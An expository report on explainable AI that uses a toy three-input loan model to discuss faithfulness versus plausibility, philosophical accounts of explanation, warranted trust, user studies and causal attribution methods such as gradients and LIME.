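# What makes a model interpretation a genuine explanation of a model's decision

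## Models, decisions, interpretations and explanations

An interpretation of a machine-learning model is a human-readable account of how the model reached an output. It may be a coloured map laid over an X-ray, a ranked list of the facts on a loan form, a diagram of the model's internal parts or a paragraph of prose. Lenders, hospitals and courts already act on the outputs of such models, and the people affected often want reasons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes how an applicant who learns why a loan was refused can prepare a stronger application, or contest a false premise in the hope of overturning the refusal. Both uses require reasons that are true of the model. An applicant who spends a year fixing something that played no part in the refusal is worse off than one who was given no reasons. It therefore matters what distinguishes an interpretation that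 explains a decision from one that only appears to.

### A small model and a large one

A hypothetical lender's model has three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady income (I), whether they have a clean repayment history (H), and whether their postcode is on a list the lender keeps (P). The model approves a loan if at least two of these are true and refuses it otherwise. Ana has all three, so the model approves her loan. Ben has only the income, so the model refuses his. From here on, "decision" means one output of a model for one input, such as the refusal of Ben's loan. The rule is small enough that anyone can keep all of it in mind and check a proposed account of Ben's refusal against it, which nobody can do with a large model.

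Large models learn their rules from data rather than having them written by hand. The most common method is supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model until it predicts well the correct outputs for a large collection of inputs. Training favours any regularity that helps with prediction, whether or not the designers intended it. Lipton points out that if the only orange things in the training pictures are basketballs, an image classifier might learn to label every orange object a basketball. It would still score well on test pictures from the same collection, so a high score doesn't show what the model responds to.

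Most of the models that are hard to explain are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple calculating units called nodes. A picture or a loan form enters the first layer as a set of numbers. Each node in the later layers multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the answer on. The last layer produces a score for each possible output, and the system usually picks the highest. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the intermediate layers compute are called activations, and they change with the input. A single node could implement the loan model by giving each input a weight of 1 and approving the loan when the sum reaches 2.

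*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) uses the example of an eighteen-layer breast-scan classifier. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained it on 41,479 mammograms to sort breast tissue by density. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time across four categories. Its owners can print out every weight and, for any scan, every activation, so no part of the calculation is secret.

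The printout is not enough, partly because a network takes too many steps between input and output for a person to follow in reasonable time, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) note in *Philosophy of science at sea*. Even a very patient person would face another difficulty they describe, because the activity of the nodes does not map easily onto features that people recognise in the data. Somebody who worked through all the arithmetic for one mammogram would arrive at the right category and could report the value of any node, but could not tell whether that value had to do with dense tissue, a quirk of the scanner or nothing that has a name.

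A network's obvious units, its individual neurons (or nodes) and weights, often don't correspond to any meaningful role, according to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Many researchers now suspect that networks spread each feature over many neurons. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that even complete knowledge of the low-level components leaves a network's behaviour opaque. People need a description in terms they can use, which a list of weights does not provide.

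### The forms that interpretations take

The most familiar form is the attribution, a score for each input meant to show how much that input contributed to the output. For Ben, an attribution would be three numbers, one each for income, history and postcode. For a picture, it is a heat map, also known as a saliency map. A common method computes the gradient (how fast the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly) and colours the pixels where the gradient is largest. Such a map applies only to the picture it was made for, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

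Another approach puts a simpler model in place of the complicated one. LIME does this locally by fitting a short weighted sum, which a person can read, to the network's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. Other methods cover all inputs at once by training a decision tree, a flowchart of questions, on the network's own outputs. Since anyone can run the network to generate more training examples, the tree can match it as closely as one likes. But trees faithful to useful networks tend to be very large, as Erasmus and colleagues observe, and pruning them reduces accuracy.

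Practitioners of mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for circuits, which are subsets of its parts and connections that are said to carry out a particular behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to break the network into simpler functional parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposals.

A model's decision can also come with written reasons, sometimes produced by a second model. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another was trained to imitate the comments human players had given about their own strategy, so nothing tied the second model's output to what the first had computed. Large language models now also write reasons for their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls the accuracy of those reasons questionable, partly because asking for reasons may itself change how the model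 arrives at its answer.

Lipton classes attributions, stand-in models and written reasons as post hoc because they account for a model's outputs after it has been trained. He contrasts them with transparency, which he divides into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether somebody can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. The loan model is simulatable and decomposable, but the example includes no information about its training.

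Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the common belief that weighted sums and decision trees are interpretable while neural networks are not. A weighted sum with thousands of terms is no easier to work through in one's head than a compact network. Its weights can also mislead. In a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism inside language models that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers had taken attention weights as a direct view of the model's reasons, until later experiments cast doubt on that.

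Circuits fit awkwardly into the scheme. Researchers look for them in trained models, which makes the work post hoc, but they are trying to find the model's mechanism. Gauderis and colleagues therefore place mechanistic work between the two poles.

### Explanation as the answer to a why-question

Most philosophers define an explanation as an answer to a why-question, according to *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022). The explanandum is what needs explaining, and the explanans is what one cites to explain it. A statement can be true without being an explanans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a guidebook entry that accurately describes the appearance of a bird species but explains nothing about its development or behaviour.

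With machine-learning models, it is easy to lose track of what is being explained, and *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) attributes much of the confusion in explainable AI (XAI) research to this. "Why did the model refuse Ben?" is a question about the model, whereas an economist could answer "Why is Ben likely to miss payments?" without looking at the model. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin et al., 2018) also separates "why" from "why should". An accurate account of how the model came to refuse Ben does not settle whether a lender ought to refuse him.

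A why-question usually implies a contrast. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's definition, which includes the contrast: a question pairs a fact $P$ with a set $X$ of alternatives, and "because $A$" can answer it only if $A$ stands in a relevance relation $R$ to the pair $\langle P, X \rangle$. The loan model's only alternative to "refuse" is "approve", but a classifier with four tissue categories has three alternatives to the one it picked, and the right answer may differ for each.

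### Four philosophical accounts, applied to a network

Erasmus and colleagues consider four well-known accounts in the philosophy of science of how an explanans must relate to its explanandum. They argue that neural networks are explainable on all four.

On the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, an explanation is a sound deductive argument that has the fact to be explained as its conclusion and needs at least one law of nature as a premise. For example, a steel ball's movement across a table can be deduced from the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody has brought a magnet close. For the breast-scan classifier, one would deduce the classification from all the weights and connections, the numbers that make up the scan, and the rule that the system outputs the most probable category.

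Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers explanations whose laws yield only probabilities. For example, a patient's recovery from a streptococcus infection can be explained by the facts that she took penicillin and that most patients who take it recover. These facts make her recovery probable but do not guarantee it. Similarly, the classifier's training procedure and training data make it probable that its outputs are accurate.

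In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining something means showing where it fits in the causal structure of the world, rather than giving an argument. The explanation cites the processes and interactions that led to it. For example, noise-cancelling works because a sound wave meets its inverse and the two interfere. In the classifier, the operations of the layers count as processes, and the signals between nodes and layers count as interactions.

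The fourth account comes from philosophers known as the new mechanists, who hold that an explanation must describe the entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, from a starting condition to an end condition, without gaps. A textbook diagram of protein synthesis, for example, shows ribosomes, RNA and what each does. In the classifier, the entities are nodes and layers, and the activity is signalling. Erasmus and colleagues see no need to include the electronics unless the classification depends on them.

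None of these accounts limits how complex an explanation can be, so a deduction with a million premises or a very complicated mechanism can still explain an output. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity never makes an output less explainable, but does make the explanation harder to understand. Understanding also depends on the person, since an engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist cannot. They call the remedy interpretation, which means producing a more understandable explanation from an existing one, for example by restricting it to a single patient, replacing the network with a simpler approximation, or writing "radiologically white tissue" wherever the original has an undefined variable $v$.

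The complete calculation does include everything the network did, but some of the argument's applications are weaker than they look. The statistical one explains why the classifier is usually accurate, not why it put this scan in this category. The deductive one needs a law, and the best candidate is a rule in a program, which an engineer could change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that philosophers have never agreed on what separates a law from a generalisation that merely happens to be true. That limits the objection, but a list of weights still contains no laws of nature, so the deductive application will not satisfy anyone who requires them.

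Beisbart and Räz also find the distinction between explaining and interpreting rather stipulative. Computer scientists who try to make a model interpretable seem to start with a model they do not understand, rather than an explanation they want to simplify. Philosophers who hold that an explanation must suit its audience object more fundamentally, because they think a deduction that nobody can follow explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can have an explanation before they understand it, and that this is a normal part of learning.

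### Which usage applies here

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish interpretation from explanation differently. In their glossary, an interpretation is a mapping from the model's full reasoning process to a human-readable format. It may be lossy, meaning it leaves things out, and it implies a causal chain in which one event in the model led to another. An explanation is the process of conveying causal information about the decision to a person.

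For Erasmus and colleagues, an interpretation starts from something that is already an explanation, so the main risk is that the new version is no easier to understand, or that simplifying it loses too much accuracy. For Jacovi and Goldberg, an interpretation involves a claim about causes, which may be false. Since false but attractive accounts are the main worry with real models, this report uses "interpretation" in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense from here on. It uses "explanation" more strictly than either paper does, to mean a correct answer to the question of why the model gave a particular output, in a form that a person can understand. A printout of every weight doesn't qualify because nobody could understand it, and a plausible story doesn't qualify if it identifies the wrong causes.

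Other authors draw these distinctions differently, and some define interpretability by what a person learns or can predict. Williams and colleagues use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, as many people in the field do, so either word may have either meaning in quotations from the literature.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An interpretation's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the interpretation is to humans. Both terms are still standard, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, defines them in nearly the same way.

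Suppose Ben receives a letter that gives his existing debts as the reason for the refusal. Lenders do care about debts, so the letter is plausible and Ben may well accept it, but it is unfaithful because the model has no input for debts. An account that mentions a list of postcodes might seem absurd to Ben, but it would still describe something the model uses.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's higher-stakes example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the interpretation is plausible but unfaithful, they argue, this may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it and the consequences are legal.

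Better user performance with an interpretation also does not show that the interpretation explains the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible, and their performance would improve. The map would be useful, but its highlights would be chosen without regard to which words mattered to the model. The case is fictional and extreme, but a milder version can arise wherever convincing interpretations happen to accompany correct outputs.

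People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection either, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the interpretation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that the model's decision-making process is not directly observable, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which can give conflicting results. The process is unobservable only in the sense that researchers can read every weight and activation but cannot read off which human-level description of those numbers is right.

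Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an interpretation can be perfectly faithful. An interpretation simplifies the model, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. They would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. A method might then be faithful enough for sorting film reviews but not for answering questions, or for one person's decision but not another's.

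## Justified confidence in a model's reasons

Ben may not be able to tell a faithful account of why he was refused from an invented one. If he believes the faithful one only because it came on the lender's letterhead, he is right by luck, since he would have believed the invented one just as firmly. Someone who relies on an interpretation therefore needs grounds for thinking it faithful. On this view, the goal of interpretability is justified human confidence about why a model decides as it does, where "justified" means that the grounds make the confidence likely to be correct.

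### Understanding the cause and predicting the result

Two definitions of interpretability set different targets for confidence in a model's reasons. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, follows Biran and Cotton in defining it as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A textbook chapter, *Interpretability*, quotes this definition and also defines it as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result, citing Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*.

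A person can predict the loan model's output without knowing its reasons. Suppose that at one branch, applicants with at least two of the three inputs (steady income, clean history, listed postcode) happen to have no other debts, and all other applicants have some. A clerk who notices this can predict the model's output every time by asking about debts. By Kim and colleagues' definition, the model is highly interpretable to the clerk. But the model has no input for debts, so if Ben paid his off on the clerk's advice, the model would refuse him again.

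Suppose an engineer tells Ben's sister that the model refused him because he had neither a clean history nor a listed postcode, and that either one would have been enough. She understands the cause of this decision but has learned nothing about applicants without a steady income. She may well assume that the model refuses them all, when in fact it approves anyone with both a clean history and a listed postcode.

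Prediction is the easier of the two to measure, because a researcher can show people an input, ask what the model will do and count the right answers. Miller's definition is closer to what an explanation needs, since someone who asks why the model refused Ben wants to know the cause. (The next section covers what makes a causal claim true.) An explanation doesn't have to include the whole chain of causes. Miller points out that most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without going back to the Big Bang.

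A model can meet either definition without being good. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives the example of a model that classifies every case as positive, which is easy to understand and predict but hard to justify using.

### What "a model's reasons" can mean

People who ask for a model's reasons may want to know what caused the output, or what would justify it. In Ben's case, the cause was that he had neither a clean history nor a listed postcode. A justification might be that people with poor repayment histories often miss payments, if that is true. People also talk as if the model were an agent that believes Ben is a bad risk and wants to avoid bad risks.

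Philosophers of action call the first two motivating and normative reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu illustrate the difference in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) with John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it for him. Getting tested is his motive for donating, but it doesn't justify the donation, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

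Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by automated decisions need normative reasons. They compare the situation to an appeal, in which the higher judge assesses the reasons the trial judge gave, not what really motivated the trial judge. Similarly, a patient low in the queue for a kidney needs to know whether the ranking is defensible, given everyone's medical need, chances of a successful transplant and right to equal treatment. Babic and colleagues also think that the motivating reasons of complex models are inaccessible, and that methods such as LIME are supposed to reveal them but don't.

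Justification matters to that patient, but it is hard to assess without knowing some causes, as two of the paper's examples show. The first is a transparent organ-allocation algorithm that weighs legitimate factors properly but also marks down patients who drive red sports cars. The example is meant to show that understanding an algorithm can destroy trust in it, which is right. But it also shows that nobody could see the ranking was indefensible until someone found out what the algorithm responded to. In the second example, a policy of treating the sickest patients first leads to many more refusals for Black patients. Whether the policy is still defensible depends on why this happens. White patients may really be sicker, or the illness may be harder to identify in Black patients.

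Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that ascribe beliefs and goals to a model. He relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. For example, it is far easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by working from its code or the flow of electrons in the computer. Zerilli thinks it is enough that ascribing beliefs to networks makes their behaviour easier to predict, and he doesn't claim that they literally have beliefs.

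His main example is a network that assigns risk scores to prisoners up for parole. Its "beliefs" include the facts in a prisoner's file and the generalisations it learned in training. One of these might be that an offender is high-risk if the offence scores above 8 for seriousness and the offender is over 21. Anyone who knows a few such rules can predict that the network will class a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence in category 7 as low-risk.

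Zerilli claims that an account of this kind is often all one needs to assess whether a decision was justified, even if it is highly idealised and does not match the network's internal computation. He gives three arguments:

- Machines are taking over jobs in which people already explain their decisions by citing beliefs and goals, and human brains are no easier to inspect than networks. It would be odd to hold the machines to a very different standard.
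- Short explanations are more useful. A council that bans tall buildings could publish brain scans of its members, but the public would learn more from hearing that they wanted to protect local recreation facilities.
- If the ascribed beliefs allow an observer to predict further decisions, this helps to verify that those beliefs were at work in the original one.

He also cites a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is a very crude description of a neural network, but it is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

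The argument from prediction is the weakest of these, because the clerk who asked about debts also predicted every decision. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which a model's inputs include age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, but not race itself. He grants that an explanation citing race would be "in some measure misleading", but considers it valuable as long as it predicts the scores. Such an explanation could alert an auditor to a discriminatory pattern, but it is the wrong answer for a prisoner who wants to know which entry in his file to challenge, because the file the model receives doesn't include race.

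To tell whether a factor matters or merely accompanies one that does, one has to predict what happens when it changes and the others stay fixed. Some of the methods Zerilli cites do this. If his account required every explanation to support such predictions, the beliefs ascribed to the model would be a compact way of stating causes, and the remaining dispute would be mostly about wording.

The comparison with people also has limits. Zerilli accepts that nobody may be able to measure how well people's stated reasons reflect their motives, so "no worse than a human" could be a low bar. He assumes machines act in good faith because supervised systems are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives, so his argument applies only to systems of that kind. He also lists cases that call for a deeper explanation, such as malfunctions and correlations that existing knowledge cannot explain.

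From here on, a model's reasons are the causes of its output.

### Being right about the output and being right about the reasons

Papers on interpretability often promise trust, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* asks whether trust means confidence in a model's performance or something else. Being confident that Ben would miss payments is different from being confident about why the model refused him. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for scientific models. An account of what a model does describes a computational object, whereas a finding that its predictions are accurate gives scientists a reason to use them as evidence about the world.

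A model's record can be good evidence that its decisions are reliable and still be no evidence of its reasons for them. Suppose one lender's model approves applicants who have at least two of an income, a listed postcode and a clean history, while a rival's model approves everyone with a clean history and ignores the other two inputs. The models agree on six of the eight possible combinations of inputs. They differ only on applicants who have an income and a listed postcode but a poor history, and on applicants who have a clean history and nothing else. If nobody of either kind has ever applied, the two models have identical records. Both refuse Ben, who has an income but a poor history and no listed postcode. A listed postcode would have got him a loan from the first lender but not from the second. However long and successful the shared record is, it cannot show whether a listed postcode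 would have changed the decision of the model that refused him.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, put the distinction in mathematical form. Let $f$ be the function that gives the correct output for each input, $g$ the function that gives the model's output, and $z$ an indicator of error:

$$z(X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(X) \neq g(X) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

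A person can be right or wrong about each of $f$, $g$ and $z$. Researchers can ask participants for the correct answer, for the model's answer, or whether the model has made a mistake. Chen and colleagues looked at 32 papers with user experiments, and every quantitative measure of understanding they knew of concerned $f$, $g$ or $z$.

Their main theoretical result is that explanations alone can improve people's understanding of $g$, but not of $f$ or $z$. The proof assumes that the new case is independent of the training data, and that the model's output is already the best prediction obtainable from the model. Under these assumptions, an explanation contains no further information about the correct answer, because it is computed from the model. To understand $f$ or $z$ better, people need some knowledge of the task. A doctor who knows where the prostate is can see that a heat map highlights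 the wrong part of a scan, and suspect an error. Someone without that knowledge can learn from the same map which part of the scan the model responded to, but not whether it was the right part.

### Grounds for confidence

Developers usually justify relying on a model by its accuracy in tests. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) objects that aggregate accuracy does not show where the model is unreliable. But a record of success is still evidence, and the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek based their 2018 theory of computational reliabilism on it. They developed the theory for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medical AI.

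*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) describes computational reliabilism as the view that people are justified in believing an opaque system's results if a reliable process produces them, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. For example, a physician might compare the system's diagnoses with those she would have made without it. Ferrario and Loi stress that, under this theory, it isn't enough for a system to be reliable if nobody has tested its reliability.

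The same idea could apply to interpretation methods as well as outputs. Ben would have good grounds for believing a method's account of his refusal if the method had usually been right about models whose workings were already known. Such a record is harder to build for explanations than for outputs, because lenders eventually find out whether a borrower repays, but they aren't told the true reasons behind a large network's decisions.

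Knowing how a model reaches its decisions is another ground for confidence. Anyone who has read the loan model's rule can work out why it refused Ben. This isn't possible with deep networks, and according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), a doctor who can't explain why a system recommended one decision over another may reasonably doubt that the decision is justified. Most people would depend on experts anyway. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes a division of labour in which experts produce the grounds for relying on a model, through documentation, validation, audits and monitoring, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so adequately. If auditors are reliable, Ben can be justified in believing them without seeing the model.

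Justified beliefs can still be true by accident. In 2021, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg introduced warranted trust to deal with this problem. They define trust in an AI system as the belief that it will meet certain explicit requirements, or "contracts", such as accuracy or non-discrimination. The trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by making a system more or less trustworthy and checking whether people's trust changes accordingly.

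Suppose a loan officer reads a careful audit of the lender's model, but the auditor received the wrong file and tested a different model. If the lender's model also happens to be trustworthy, the officer's belief is justified and true but not warranted, because the officer would have believed the same thing if the model had been untrustworthy. The same test applies to reasons. If Ben would have received the same letter whatever the model had responded to, his confidence in the letter is not warranted, even if the letter happens to be correct.

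Ferrario and Loi use these ideas to define when explanations foster trust. They understand trust as reliance without monitoring, so the more a doctor checks a system's outputs, the less she trusts it. Explainability fosters trust if and only if it both supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads the user to monitor it less. A physician may be right to stop checking a system if she has used it many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its logic with the engineers, but not if she stops because colleagues were enthusiastic or the interface is pleasant.

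They conclude that explanations rarely foster a user's trust in this sense. Developers can test a system's reliability whether or not it comes with explanations. Explanations may help them find and fix bugs, but developers then have to test whether the new version is better. A doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is monitoring the system, which is the opposite of trusting it.

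The conclusion is different if the question is whether patients should trust the doctor and the system together, which Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a classifier about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The classifier is more accurate on average than doctors of similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. A heat map then shows that the classification depended mostly on pixels far from the lesion, and the dermatologist disregards the classification. Explanations can help doctors catch errors like this only if the doctors don't trust the classifier completely. If explanations do help, the dyad becomes more reliable and patients have more reason to trust it.

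The example depends on the heat map being faithful. If the map is wrong about which pixels mattered, the dermatologist may reject a correct diagnosis from a system with a better record. The example also depends on doctors being able to use explanations to spot errors, a question Ferrario and Loi leave to experiments.

### What explanations did to people's judgement

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression model, which multiplies each of an apartment's features by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds up the results.

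The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two models' rounded predictions matched for every apartment shown, so any difference between the four groups had to come from the presentation. After practising on ten apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which is unusual, and the model predicted prices for them that were much too high.

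Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so it was the most interpretable version by Kim and colleagues' definition. But they did not follow it more closely than others followed the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, even though people's own estimates were less accurate than the model's. Seeing the coefficients also made participants less likely to correct the model's mistakes on the two unusual apartments.

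The researchers used the other experiments to look for the reason. The results held up when they scaled the prices down to typical American levels. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants saw a note highlighting the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail had overloaded people and made them overlook the unusual number of bathrooms.

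The participants were laypeople recruited online for a flat payment of \$2.50, and dermatologists judging skin lesions may well do better. But the displayed coefficients were the model's own, so the problem cannot have been an unfaithful explanation. Even an accurate account of how a model works can make people worse at judging its outputs.

Plausibility also affects how much people rely on a model. Chen and colleagues ran experiments that controlled how much participants could use their own intuitions about the task. Participants agreed with the predicted label more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. They also agreed more often when the researchers had removed the intuitions. Chen and colleagues caution that the experiments do not directly confirm their theorem.

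People may be better at judging when to trust a model if they are told how confident it is than if they are shown how it works. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which stating the model's confidence in its prediction did more to match people's trust to the model's reliability than showing a graph of feature contributions. Confidence figures help people judge a model's outputs rather than its reasons, and they must be accurate to do so. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) reports that the standard confidence figure for deep networks tends to be more inflated the less an input resembles the training data.

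### Does a good record make explanation unnecessary?

These results support an objection to seeking explanations at all. If explanations often fail to improve people's judgement, and tests can show that a model performs well, perhaps good performance is all the justification anyone needs. Babic and colleagues use the example of paracetamol, which doctors and patients have trusted for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Citing a 2019 paper by Alex London on black-box medical decisions, they attribute trust in such drugs mainly to the institutions that develop, test and approve them. They conclude that people can trust a model without understanding it as long as it is reliable and its use is ethically justifiable.

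But a record of success only supports confidence in new cases that resemble the old ones in relevant ways. Zerilli discusses a medical example in which a system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The test data contained the same pattern, so a good score would not have revealed the problem. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could safely go without intensive treatment, it would have withdrawn the care that made the predictions true. Someone who knew that the model used asthma to predict recovery could have seen the danger in advance.

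The two loan models with identical records pose the same problem. If a new housing estate brings in the first applicants to combine an income, a listed postcode and a poor history, one model will approve them all and the other will refuse them. A lender can predict this from the models' rules but not from their records.

Scorzato argues more generally that statistics alone can never establish a model's reliability. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and they can make different predictions about the next case, so every estimate of error rests on assumptions that the data cannot fully justify. This problem is worse for deep networks because their assumptions are so complex. Test results may also overstate a model's reliability. Many researchers use the same few datasets, so what they know about the test data can influence how they design new models, and they are more likely to publish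 successes than failures. Networks also misclassify adversarial examples, often with more than 99 per cent confidence, even though these images look to people just like ones the networks classify correctly.

This does not show that every decision needs its own explanation. Scorzato is concerned with understanding the model as a whole, and a heat map for one scan may give little information about how the model will treat other patients. Understanding a model also does not remove all risk. Scorzato notes that scientists tested Newton's laws extensively for over two centuries before discovering that they do not always hold.

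The objection still holds when someone can check each output independently. A chemist who uses a model to suggest new drugs can test the candidates in a laboratory, and a programmer can run suggested code. The check then provides the justification, and the model only speeds up the search. A long record of success in varied conditions can also be better evidence than an explanation. Ferrario and Loi point out that it would be wrong to consider an explainable model with limited testing more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more diverse, cases. The record may be enough for a lender who only wants to know how many borrowers will repay, and whose applicants change little from year to year. But Ben needs the model's reasons, because he wants to know what to change before he applies again.

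## The causal link between inputs and output

Advice on what Ben should change requires a claim about causes. His form may show a poor history, and most people the model refuses may have one too, but neither fact implies that a clean history would have got him the loan. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, argue that holding certain inputs responsible for an output is a causal claim, because asking why the model refused him means asking what caused the refusal. Correlations cannot support such a claim when one input influences both the output and other inputs. The clerk's predictions, for example, were based on debts that correlated perfectly with the decisions but caused none of them.

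### The model as a causal system

The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both analyse causation in terms of interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the system to run as before. Roughly, on Woodward's account, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. Pearl's notation distinguishes causation from association. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is its probability when somebody sets $X$ to $x$. The two differ when $X$ is a barometer reading and $Y$ is a storm, because a storm is more likely when the reading falls on its own but not when somebody pushes the needle down by hand.

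*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) applies Pearl's structural causal models to neural networks. A structural causal model lists the variables in a system, gives an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes, and assigns probabilities to outside influences. In a network without randomness, the variables are the layers and the output, the equations are the network's own arithmetic, and the outside influence is the input. Scientists usually have to infer such equations from data, but the owner of a network already has them.

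Counterfactual questions concern a single case, such as what the model would have decided if Ben's history had been clean. Pearl's method is to work out the outside influences in the actual case, change the variable in question and recalculate. This is hard in most of the world. Khademi and Honavar give the example of a patient who has had surgery. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without it, so researchers estimate this from similar patients. With the loan model, one can enter Ben's form again with the history changed and see that the model approves it. (If a model makes random choices, the second run must repeat them.)

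An output depends counterfactually on an input if a different value of that input would have changed the output, with everything else unchanged. Ben's refusal depends on his history and postcode, but not on his income, because the model would have refused him without it too. The model would still have approved Ana if any single input had been removed, so her approval has no cause if causation is just counterfactual dependence. Philosophers have developed more elaborate definitions of causation for such cases.

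Some interventions require much more computation than others. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* that testing a change to an input takes one more run of the network, whereas testing a different training choice means training a new network.

### What gradients, LIME and Shapley values compute

Attribution methods summarise the effects of many such changes as one score per input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies these methods by their mathematical choices, including how they define an absent input and what they compare the actual input with. These choices affect the scores even for a model as small as the lender's.

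When the loan model runs on a single node, the gradient of the sum $I + H + P$ is 1 for every input and every applicant. A small increase in any one input would therefore cause an equal increase in the sum if the others stayed fixed. This is of little use to Ben, who cannot get a slightly cleaner history. The gradient also gives the income he already has the same score as the history he lacks.

*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) describes how LIME gets the data for its weighted sum. LIME makes altered copies of the input, for example by removing patches of a picture or setting some values to zero. It then runs the model on each copy and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Ben's form has three inputs, and approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. If LIME counts only Ben's form and the three forms that differ from it in one input,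 the weights in the sum are 0 for income, 1 for history and 1 for postcode. If it counts all eight possible forms equally, each weight is 0.5. The first set of weights shows which single changes would get Ben a loan, and the second shows each input's average effect across all possible forms. LIME's explanation therefore depends on how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original.

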